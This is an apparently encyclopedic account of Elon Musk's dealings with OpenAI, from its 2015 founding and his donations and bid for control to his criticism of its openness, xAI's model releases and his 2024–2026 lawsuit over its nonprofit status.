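# Elon Musk and OpenAI: from co-founder and funder to opponent in court

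## Founding, funding and the fight for control, 2015–2018

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, co-founded the AI laboratory OpenAI in December 2015 and was its largest early donor. He left its board in February 2018 after failing to win control of a planned for-profit version. In March 2023 he formed a competitor, xAI. Since 2024 he has sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit purpose, and has bid $97.4 billion for it. In May 2026 a jury found that he had brought his main lawsuit too late.

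The quarrel is unusually well documented because both sides have published private messages to win it. OpenAI posted selected emails on its website in March and December 2024. Musk's lawyers filed many more in court, along with pages from the journal of OpenAI's president. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* lists the emails in date order and marks which ones came from OpenAI's posts.

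### The founders and their fear of Google

Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, proposed the project to Musk by email on 25 May 2015. Altman thought nobody could stop humanity from building very powerful AI, so "someone other than Google" should build it first. The goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Greg Brockman, a former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a leading neural-network researcher at Google, joined them as founders. Altman and Musk became co-chairs.

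Google owned DeepMind, the London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, which most people in AI considered the front-runner. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

Much of the surviving record of the 2017 negotiations passed through Shivon Zilis, a Musk employee who acted as his liaison to OpenAI. In March 2018 she was still advising Musk that she should stay off OpenAI's board, which she later joined.

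The founders argued for years over legal form. A nonprofit has no owners, and its assets must serve its stated charitable purpose. It can take donations but has no shares to sell. An ordinary American company, or "C corp", sells shares and works for its shareholders. A public benefit corporation, which the founders called a "B-corp", also sells shares, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside returns. In March 2019, OpenAI settled on a "capped-profit" company, a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control with a limit on what investors could earn. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

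Musk had doubts about a pure nonprofit from the start. "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit," he wrote to Altman on 20 November 2015, in an email that OpenAI (2024) published in December 2024 under a heading to the effect that he had questioned the nonprofit. His stated reason was narrow. He thought paying researchers a nonprofit salary plus Y Combinator stock would muddle their incentives. On 8 December 2015 he drafted an opening for the launch announcement that described OpenAI as a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns".

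### The $1 billion pledge and what Musk gave

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them on 22 November 2015 that this would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and that they should announce $1 billion. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide," he wrote. OpenAI then announced that its donors had committed $1 billion. It received about $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2020, according to the tax filings that OpenAI (2025) cited in a court motion.

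Sources put Musk's contribution to OpenAI at $38 million, $44 million or "less than $45 million". The lowest figure has the best support. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers used it in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. She counted quarterly gifts of $5 million in 2016 and 2017, plus $12.7 million in office rent from September 2016 to September 2020. Without the rent, the total is about $25 million, or five quarterly payments. Musk accepted the $38 million figure at trial in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." In 2023 he had written on X that he had donated $100 million.

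The $44 million figure comes from Musk's side in 2024, before the two parties had exchanged records. OpenAI (2024) wrote "less than $45 million" in a blog post that March, which is consistent with both $44 million and $38 million. The total was hard to count because Musk gave indirectly, first through YC.org, a charity that held funds for OpenAI until it had its own tax exemption, and then through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund takes ownership of the donor's money and passes it on at the donor's suggestion, so the fund, not Musk, is the formal giver. Gifts in kind may also have blurred the total slightly. The Republic gave it as $40 million plus four Tesla cars, though four cars would not account for the $6 million difference.

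Musk's share of the donations also depends on the date. His $38 million is 28.5% of $133.2 million, close to the 28% that Altman gave in testimony, according to *Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026). But OpenAI depended heavily on Musk for its first two years, and in November 2017 Brockman noted Musk's complaint that he had not expected to be "70% of the cash contributions".

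### Why donations came to look too small

In 2017 OpenAI's researchers were training a program to play the video game Dota 2. On 12 June Sutskever told Musk that every experiment on the simplest version, one-on-one play, already used more than a thousand processor cores. He wanted ten times as many GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, within a month or two. Musk answered that they should find the cheapest way "to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

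Sutskever made the longer argument on 12 July, writing that breakthroughs in AI had come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose their train of thought if they wait longer for a result. He argued that a laboratory's discoveries therefore depended on how much computing it could do in about a week. He asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year, with spending to rise exponentially after that. He wrote that AGI might take "less than $10B in hardware". Ten billion dollars is about 75 times what OpenAI had raised in donations by the end of 2020.

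The next day Musk met the others to discuss a merger with Cerebras, a chip startup, and they also talked about OpenAI's structure. OpenAI says that he and the others decided together that summer to go for-profit. Its evidence from the July meeting is a text Brockman sent Zilis that night, reporting that Musk had said the nonprofit was "def the right one early on, may not be the right one now". This is Brockman's paraphrase, and the remark is tentative, but Musk's own messages soon suggested a similar view. On 21 July he forwarded an article on China's AI plans as "another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a timetable that had OpenAI become a for-profit in 2018, and Musk said he had a "tentative game plan" of his own. On 11 August the program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota. Musk wrote that night that it was "time to make the next step for OpenAI" and called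 the win "the triggering event".

### Musk's terms

The first proposal, in August, was to split the shares equally among the four founders. Musk refused it. Brockman testified in 2026 that Musk ended the meeting by saying he could start another AI company with a single tweet, according to Lopatto's (2026) trial coverage for The Verge.

On 28 August Zilis sent Musk her notes of a weekend conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. According to the notes, the two men could accept Musk having near-full control for the first two or three years if he put in enough hours. Their one fixed condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start a company.

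Talks continued anyway. According to notes of a September call, Musk asked how to get from a nonprofit to something that was an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" and also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". His lawyers later quoted the words about philanthropy as proof that he had insisted OpenAI stay charitable. OpenAI published the rest of the exchange in *The truth Elon left out* in January 2026. It shows that Musk wanted a company with a charitable character and was not insisting on a charity alone. He was planning a for-profit while saying that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form".

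Musk also wanted majority ownership. Texts between Zilis and Brockman on 4 September describe him as "fairly non-negotiable" on owning 50–60%. Brockman testified that Musk said he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. Altman testified that Musk at one point proposed 90% for himself. Musk said at trial that he sought a majority at first and expected his share to shrink as other investors came in. According to The Verge's *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*, he said, "I needed to make sure it would go in the right direction," and added that he was supplying most of the capital.

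Musk described his plan for the board in an email to Sutskever on 13 September. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold one seat each. Investors in the first round, in which Musk would own a supermajority, would appoint four members. Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that "this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to twelve people, and probably sixteen, as investors and independent directors joined.

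| Directors on the board | Musk's appointees | Musk's share of the votes | Votes needed to admit one more director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 4/7 (57%) | 6 |
| 12 | 4 | 4/12 (33%) | 11 |
| 16 | 4 | 4/16 (25%) | 15 |

Musk's "min comfort level" was a quarter of the votes. The problem is in the last column, because Musk wanted every new director to have the consent of all but one of the existing directors. Any two directors could therefore block a candidate. On a board of seven, two of Musk's four appointees could block every candidate and so preserve his majority. The other founders could also block candidates, but only Musk benefited from a board that stayed the same size. Removing a director required the same near-unanimous vote, and Musk offered no deadline for expanding the board.

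"This will change quickly" was therefore a prediction about what Musk would allow, and nothing in the email bound him to it. He may well have meant it, since he wrote in the same message that if everyone they invited onto the board turned out to be against them, "we should probably lose". At trial he compared the plan to his stake in Tesla, which fell from a majority to about 15%. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, OpenAI replied that he had given no assurance that he would ever give up his board majority, which is correct as far as the email's wording goes.

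Two days later, on 15 September, Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation under the name Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. OpenAI published the registration in December 2024. At trial, Musk did not claim that he opposed a for-profit OpenAI in principle, which would have been hard to reconcile with the registration. He said he objected to turning a nonprofit into a for-profit business.

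### "Honest Thoughts"

Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting the proposed structure, but on 20 September they raised objections in an email to Musk and Altman with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he did not want such control, but had also said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he claimed to hate the job. They argued that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

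OpenAI's 2024 summary of this email quotes only the passages about Musk. In the full text, which OpenAI printed underneath, the two men also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They admitted that the prospect of money had kept them from pressing the question of control, and that they "did not speak our full truth" in the talks.

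Musk replied nine minutes later. "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit," he wrote. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, since otherwise he was "a fool" paying for their startup, and added, "Discussions are over." Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" OpenAI's version of the exchange shows this answer sent in the same minute as Musk's email, while the court's copy shows it sent the next morning. On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wished to continue with the nonprofit. Musk later based his lawsuit on these assurances.

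Brockman testified that Musk's quarterly gifts had already stopped during the negotiations. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered OpenAI's salaries and running costs, while Musk kept paying the rent.

Explaining the breakdown to the jury in 2026, Musk said the others "had gone back on what they had agreed" and wanted as many shares as possible for themselves. He believed Altman had first supported his proposal and then turned Brockman and Sutskever against it. "Honest Thoughts" lends this some support, since it credits Altman with having "stood his ground" on control while Brockman and Sutskever were ready to give way. Musk said he did not recall discussing who would be chief executive.

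Altman testified that he grew uneasy when the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI after his death. Altman recalled Musk answering, "maybe I should pass it to my children" (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Brockman said that Musk had called an early forerunner of ChatGPT "stupid" in front of the people building it, and that the co-founders feared he lacked the patience to run the company (Bloomberg Law, *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI*, 2026).

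### Brockman's journal

According to OpenAI, Zilis passed on Musk's conditions for carrying on in early October. The conditions were that Brockman and Sutskever "commit" to the nonprofit by giving Musk two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. The two were still considering the conditions on 6 November, when Brockman wrote the journal notes that became the best-known evidence in the case.

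Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman as concluding in November 2017 that "we truly want the b-corp". In OpenAI's longer extract, he added that it was "not super clear how we get there". Sutskever had said the same day that he could "be made happy in the non-profit world". Brockman had no settled plan, but he went on to rank a B-corp with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second and quitting third.

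The lawyers also quoted Brockman's worry about telling Musk they were committed to the nonprofit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". The context helps OpenAI, because Brockman was explaining why he should not make the promise. He then drafted something more candid to say, that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. But Zilis had already told Musk in September that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit.

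Another passage is more damaging to OpenAI when read in full. Brockman wrote that if they went for-profit, Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting to do it. Musk's lawyers left out the end of the sentence, "just without him". OpenAI maintains that it never hid its preference from Musk or his staff, and this line is the strongest evidence against that.

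Brockman wrote his most quoted line after a meeting with Musk about fundraising. "It'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him," he wrote, and converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In context, Brockman was describing something he thought he should not do, and he had just noted that Musk had been "super supportive" of their attempt to raise money. Musk's side reads the line as Brockman describing his own scheme. Sixteen months later OpenAI created a for-profit arm without Musk but kept the nonprofit in control, so it is still open to argument whether this amounted to a conversion.

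OpenAI's context explains less about the journal entries on money. In September Brockman had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Days after the November notes he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". The judge quoted both entries in the order, which is on FindLaw. Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion by May 2026, and Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked why he had not given most of it to the foundation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* quoted him calling the publicity "very painful" and the journal "deeply personal".

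### Tesla, the coin offering and Musk's exit

OpenAI says that a few weeks after the September break, Musk called the failure of the for-profit a happy accident, because it could never have raised enough money, and began pressing for a merger with Tesla. The others did not want to work at Tesla and tried to raise money from donors first. Musk warned Brockman that philanthropists would "run to the hills" when they saw a figure of $10 billion.

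The founders then considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, to raise that $10 billion. OpenAI says Musk agreed to the plan in mid-January 2018. On 21 January Altman told him that OpenAI's safety staff had "a lot of concerns". Ten days later Musk dropped the idea, predicting a "massive loss of credibility".

In the same email, of 31 January, he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He named two possible paths, "perhaps both simultaneously". One was to greatly expand OpenAI, with more donations and a stronger board, and the other was to greatly expand Tesla's AI work. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 timeline that he saw failure as certain "unless we merged into Tesla", which goes beyond what he wrote that day. He narrowed the options to Tesla the following morning, when he forwarded a note from Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who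 had left OpenAI for Tesla. Karpathy proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla build self-driving cars, and the sales would pay for AI research. Musk called this "exactly right" but still thought the odds of matching Google were small.

In his reply to the January email, Brockman wrote that OpenAI should try its best to "remain a non-profit" because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground". But he also reported a "very large appetite for investments", as opposed to donations, and said Altman was working on a new way to raise money.

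On 20 February 2018, Musk told the staff he was leaving. The public explanation was a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's growing AI work. This was accurate, since he told the staff he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, but it omitted his failed bid for control and his belief that OpenAI could not raise enough money. According to OpenAI, he encouraged the team to pursue its own path to billions of dollars a year. He agreed to keep donating and advising, and paid just under $10 million more in rent. On 25 March, Zilis reminded him that he was still technically a director and needed to send a one-line resignation.

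Musk made his bleakest forecast on 26 December 2018, when he told Sutskever and Brockman that "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." OpenAI has often repeated the number, usually without the condition. He wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He closed by saying he hoped he was wrong.

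## From ally to public critic, 2018–2023, and the question of openness

Musk left OpenAI on outwardly friendly terms. In August 2018 he publicly congratulated its team for beating human players at a video-game event, Brown reports in *OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk says secretive A.I. firm 'should be more open'*.

In February 2019 Musk first hinted at a disagreement. "I didn't agree with some of what OpenAI team wanted to do," he posted on Twitter, and it was "just better to part ways on good terms" (Futurism). He also cited his workload at Tesla and SpaceX, and said he had not been closely involved for more than a year (Bloomberg, *Elon Musk Left OpenAI to Focus on Tesla, SpaceX*, 2019). That same week, OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-2, a program that writes text, but had withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Musk distanced himself from the company in his posts but did not object to that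 decision.

On 6 March 2019 Altman emailed Musk a draft of the capped-profit announcement. He added that OpenAI was discussing "a multi-billion dollar investment" and wanted Musk's advice on it. In his published response five days later, Musk sent Altman a Bloomberg story headlined "AI Research Group Co-Founded by Elon Musk Starts For-Profit Arm" and asked him to state explicitly that Musk had "no financial interest" in the new arm. Altman replied "on it" seven minutes later.

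OpenAI describes this as Musk's "only feedback" on the draft. The full exchange in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* suggests that he was reacting to a headline with his name in it, so his feedback is weak evidence that he approved of the plan. But the draft he received explained the profit cap and the coming need for "many billions of dollars", and the published messages contain no objection from him.

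### Complaints about secrecy and Microsoft, 2020

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, a Twitter user asked whether the nonprofit was sliding toward a for-profit model on the strength of its early goodwill. Musk replied in February 2020, after MIT Technology Review published a critical article about OpenAI. "Unfortunately, I must agree that these are reasonable concerns," he wrote.

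Musk wrote the same day that OpenAI "should be more open" and that his confidence in Dario Amodei "for safety is not high". Amodei was then OpenAI's research director and later co-founded a rival laboratory, Anthropic. Musk also wrote that all organisations developing advanced AI should be regulated, "including Tesla".

In September 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products. "This does seem like the opposite of open," Musk posted. "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." CNN (2020) described the licence as exclusive but noted that other customers could still use GPT-3 through OpenAI's online service. Those customers could send text to the model and get text back, but could not inspect the model or run it themselves.

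Musk disliked Microsoft's influence before he became a rival of OpenAI. In September 2016, Altman sent him draft terms under which Microsoft would sell OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, and OpenAI would promote Microsoft's products to other developers. Musk wrote that this "made me feel nauseous". He accepted a revised deal after Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement and agreed that either side could leave at any time.

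### "Bait and switch"

Musk took the complaint to Altman privately on 23 October 2022, a few days before completing his purchase of Twitter. "I was disturbed to see OpenAI with a $20B valuation," he texted. "I provided almost all the seed, A and most of B round funding." He called it "a bait and switch".

Altman told Zilis that he did not know what Musk meant by seed, A and B. These are the names of a startup's early investment rounds, and OpenAI had been a charity taking donations. Zilis was also unsure, and wondered whether Musk was upset about having no stock, about the company still using the OpenAI name, or about its direction. She confirmed that stock "was offered to him and was declined at the time", although she thought Altman had asked him about it directly.

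That evening Altman told Musk, "I agree this feels bad." He said the earlier offer of equity was still open and added that he had no equity himself. He said OpenAI had seen no other way to raise enough money and still "give the AGI to humanity". Musk proposed meeting later in the week.

OpenAI published these messages in December 2024 to show that Musk could have had a stake, and they do show that. Zilis's account is credible because she was close to Musk and has four children with him. But a donor who had turned down shares could still object to a charity becoming a $20 billion business. Musk's text could express either that objection or an early backer's regret at owning none of the business. The date of the text later mattered to whether he had sued in time.

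### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within days Musk, who controlled Twitter, wrote that "we are not far from dangerously strong AI" and paused OpenAI's access to Twitter's data. He said he needed to know more about OpenAI's governance and revenue plans. According to Fortune (2022), he wrote, "OpenAI was started as open-source & non-profit. Neither are still true."

In January 2023 Microsoft invested billions more. On 17 February Musk posted that OpenAI was meant to be a nonprofit counterweight to Google, and that he had named it "Open" AI because it was meant to be open source. He wrote that it had become "a closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft", which was "not what I intended at all" (Fortune (2023)).

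Altman was trying to repair the relationship. On 9 February he had asked Zilis whether it was a "good idea for me to tweet something nice about Elon", according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Secretly Texted Musk’s Baby Mama for Help*. The day after Musk's post, Altman wrote to him, calling him "my hero", admitting that OpenAI had made mistakes, and saying that it "really fucking hurts when you publicly attack openai". He argued that OpenAI had achieved their shared aim, since neither Google nor anyone else was on a path to sole control of AGI. Musk apologised for being hurtful but added, "the fate of civilization is at stake." The exchange became public as a court exhibit in January 2026 (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *2023 email*, 2026).

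### xAI and the pause letter

Musk formed xAI on 9 March 2023. It was a public benefit corporation, like the company his wealth manager had registered for OpenAI in 2017. Six days later he posted that he was confused about how a nonprofit he had funded had become a for-profit worth $30 billion, and asked, "If this is legal, why doesn't everyone do it?" The same evening the physicist Max Tegmark warned that "an unregulated race to the bottom will end badly for the human race", and Musk replied, "I agree!" (Fortune (2023)). Musk had already entered that race with xAI, which he did not announce until July.

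Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter dated 22 March that asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before. Musk signed, as did many researchers with no stake in a competitor, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. OpenAI later argued that because only it had a system at GPT-4's level, "this was a call for only OpenAI to stop development".

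That overstates the letter's proposal, since any laboratory trying to overtake GPT-4 would have had to stop at the same point. In practice, though, the burden would have been very uneven, because OpenAI would have had to halt its next model at once while competitors could have spent the six months catching up. The pause would not have held back xAI, which trained its first model, Grok-1, in October 2023, after the pause would have ended. Grok-1 was also weaker than GPT-4, so the limit would not have applied to it.

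Musk therefore had a commercial interest in the pause that the letter's readers did not know about. There is also good evidence that he was worried about AI. He had called it an "existential threat" in 2017 and, during a public quarrel with Mark Zuckerberg, "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", as Huddleston reported in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* (2018). In April 2016, replying to a press question about Zuckerberg's criticism, he wrote to an aide that no single company or person should control AI, and "That is why we created OpenAI." His 2020 call for regulation included his own company. He also told Altman that civilisation was at stake, in a private message with no public audience to impress.

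Musk's worry about AI was consistent with developing it himself. In 2015 he and Altman had responded to the danger of Google's AI by building their own, and in 2023 Musk responded to the danger of OpenAI's in the same way. So his fear was probably sincere, but he may also have had other reasons for signing the letter.

### What OpenAI promised about openness

In its December 2015 launch statement, OpenAI set the goal of advancing AI "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world, but it did not promise to publish everything.

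The founders had privately planned for exceptions to openness. In June 2015 Altman proposed "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced", and Musk answered, "Agree on all." In November Altman told him that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. In his reply, Musk criticised other parts of the plan but not that one.

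The best-known email on the subject dates from 2 January 2016. A correspondent whose name is redacted had warned Musk that open-sourcing AI could make it more dangerous, and had linked to a blog post titled "Should AI Be Open?" Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever replied that the post was about a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable. He argued that if this happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build the unsafe kind. As AGI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

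When OpenAI quoted this in March 2024, it left out the end of Sutskever's sentence, where he added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". The omitted words help Musk a little, because they show that the founders expected to be fully open for some time. They also make openness sound like a way to attract staff more than a principle.

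"Yup" is weak evidence on its own, but Musk agreed to the same idea twice more. In March 2016 Brockman sent him a draft answer for Wired magazine, which had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman wrote that this was the best approach for now, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk replied, "Sounds good." In April 2018 Altman sent him the draft OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles. According to the draft, OpenAI published most of its research but expected that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Musk replied, "Sounds fine."

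### Whether his agreement answers the charge

Musk first sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024 in a California state court, alleging that it had become "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune (2024)). He demanded that OpenAI resume publishing all of its research. OpenAI replied that Musk had always understood that the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. He later withdrew the suit.

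Musk can reasonably argue that he agreed to secrecy only for the sake of safety. Sutskever, Brockman and the Charter all gave danger as the reason for withholding research, and none of them called for secrecy to protect sales. Yet the GPT-4 technical report gave both competition and safety as reasons for disclosing nothing about the model's size or training methods. In his three short replies, Musk had not agreed to secrecy for competitive reasons.

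Another email weakens this reply. In February 2018, Musk forwarded a note by Karpathy and called it "exactly right". The note was mostly about merging OpenAI with Tesla, but in it Karpathy also argued against openness on competitive grounds. He wrote that if OpenAI could not compete with Google and continued to "do research in open", it might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and use it at a larger scale. Musk was probably endorsing the Tesla plan and not every step that led to it, but he raised no objection.

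Musk's 2024 complaint also undermined his own argument. It described GPT-4 as the world's first AGI, according to Fortune (2024). If that was right, OpenAI had reached the stage at which Sutskever had said it should share less, and Musk had agreed.

The emails thus show that Musk knew from the start that OpenAI might stop publishing, so he cannot fairly say that closing its most advanced models broke an understanding that everything would be open. But they do not refute the rest of his February 2023 charge, which concerned profit and Microsoft's influence rather than publication. Sutskever's definition of "Open" also required that everyone share in the benefits. OpenAI says it meets that condition by offering a free version of ChatGPT to hundreds of millions of people.

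### How open xAI has been

xAI's own releases show what Musk does when the choice is his. Less than three weeks after suing, on 17 March 2024, xAI published the weights of Grok-1. These are the trained parameters, which let others run and modify a model. The licence, Apache 2.0, allows almost any use, including commercial use. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, noted that xAI disclosed very little about the training data.

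xAI released the next set of weights in August 2025. They belonged to Grok 2, which Musk called Grok 2.5 and described as "our best model last year". This time the licence was xAI's own. It allowed free research and non-commercial use, set conditions on commercial use, and banned using the model to train other large AI models (The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*). The AI engineer Tim Kellogg said it had "some anti-competitive terms", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. OpenAI had released two open-weight models of its own earlier that month, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under Apache 2.0. They were its first open language models since GPT-2, and it kept its flagship closed.

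Musk promised at the time to release Grok 3's weights in about six months. Asked in February 2026 whether he still would, he replied "Yes" (TechBriefly, 2026). He does not appear to have released them since.

| Model | Introduced | Weights published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | Apache 2.0 |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | August 2025 | xAI's own, with restrictions |
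| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Promised for about February 2026, no sign of release by December 2026 | None yet |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | No | None |

The company, now called SpaceXAI, has published the code for some of its other software. In January 2026 it released the code that recommends posts on X, formerly Twitter. In July it released the code for Grok Build, its programming tool. A day earlier, users had discovered that the tool could upload whole folders of their private files to the company's servers (Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*). Neither release included the weights of a Grok language model.

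In August 2026 SpaceXAI launched a new flagship, Grok 4.6 (SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026)). The newest Grok weights available for download still date from 2024. Musk has never published a flagship model's weights on the day he launched it, and his 2024 lawsuit demanded far more than that from OpenAI. This does not make his case against OpenAI wrong, because xAI never took charitable donations on a promise of openness.

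## The lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit promise, 2024–2026

Musk's case depended on showing that OpenAI held his donations in a charitable trust. A donor to a charity normally gives up any say over the money. But if the donor gives it for a particular charitable purpose and the charity accepts it on those terms, this creates a charitable trust, and the charity has a legal duty to use the money only for that purpose. A conditional gift, by contrast, goes back to the donor if the charity breaks the condition. California courts prefer to read a gift as a trust, and they treat it as returnable only if the gift document expressly says so. Musk had no such document, so he had to argue that his donations were held in trust.

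A charitable trust benefits the public, so the state's attorney general traditionally enforces it. But attorneys general have many charities to watch, and a donor may care more than they do about what became of a particular gift. The Restatement, an influential summary of American trust law, used to deny donors the right to sue, but its third edition allows them to.

Musk also alleged fraud and unjust enrichment. Fraud depends on what the speaker believed at the time. If Altman promised in 2015 to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, meant it, and changed his mind in 2019, he committed no fraud, but he could still have breached a trust. For unjust enrichment, the claimant has to show that the defendant kept a benefit that it would be unfair to keep, even if nobody lied. A court can make the defendant hand over the gain even if it far exceeds the claimant's loss, which is how $38 million in donations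 could lead to a claim for $134 billion.

### From state court to federal court

Musk's first suit, filed in state court in February 2024, relied mainly on a contract claim. He said the founders had made a "founding agreement" to keep OpenAI nonprofit and open, but he had no signed contract saying so. OpenAI responded on 5 March by publishing its first batch of emails, chosen to show that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit. He withdrew the suit in June, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and gave no reason.

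He sued again in federal court on 5 August 2024. The complaint he filed on 14 November had 26 claims. Zilis joined him as a plaintiff, as did xAI, which made the case partly a complaint by one AI company that another had hurt its business. The new defendants were Microsoft, Reid Hoffman and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee who had been a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board. Musk also named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a defendant, but only because Bonta had not responded to Musk's efforts to add him as a plaintiff.

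### The injunction

That month Musk asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep OpenAI as it was until trial. He had to show that he was likely to win, that without the order he would suffer harm that could not be repaired later, and that fairness and the public interest favored the order. She denied the request on 4 March 2025 in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

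Three of Musk's four requests failed badly. xAI said OpenAI had told investors not to fund its competitors, but xAI relied on three newspaper articles and could not produce a declaration from any investor. Altman swore that OpenAI had told some investors only that they would lose access to its confidential information if they took an active stake in a competitor. xAI had also raised more than $11 billion, which made it hard to argue that investors were avoiding it. A complaint about overlapping Microsoft and OpenAI boards failed because Hoffman and Templeton had left OpenAI's board before Musk raised it. A self-dealing claim failed because neither Musk nor Zilis still belonged to OpenAI.

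The judge took the fourth request, to stop the conversion to a for-profit, much more seriously. She rejected OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence Altman and Brockman had sought Musk's money on a charitable promise. The early emails described altruistic aims, and the two men had reassured Musk in 2017 when he seemed upset. But no contract or gift document set out any terms, and some evidence suggested Musk himself had considered making OpenAI a for-profit. She called his chance of success "a toss-up", which is not enough for an injunction.

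Assuming a trust existed, the judge leaned toward Musk on the other questions. OpenAI's founders had declared in its incorporation papers that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable". Because gifts to a charity are tax-deductible, the public helps pay for it. The judge agreed that using this public money to fund a for-profit conversion would cause irreparable harm, and that preventing a breach would serve the public interest. She also found that Musk could sue as a donor, at least for the purposes of the motion.

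The judge offered to try this claim early, in the autumn of 2025, because the full case would probably not be ready until 2027 or 2028. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told Law360 that they would accept (*Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). The trial eventually began in April 2026.

### Outside parties and the restructuring

Meta had written to Bonta in December 2024 asking him to stop the conversion. It argued that investors would otherwise start companies as nonprofits, collect the tax benefits and convert once there was money to be made. The judge recognised a similar harm three months later, though Meta, as a competitor, had its own reasons to slow OpenAI down.

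The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department filed a joint statement in January 2025. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* described the filing as "Supporting Elon Musk", but the filing addressed only antitrust law. The agencies argued that a director's resignation does not by itself end a claim about overlapping boards, and took no position on the facts. The judge dismissed that claim anyway.

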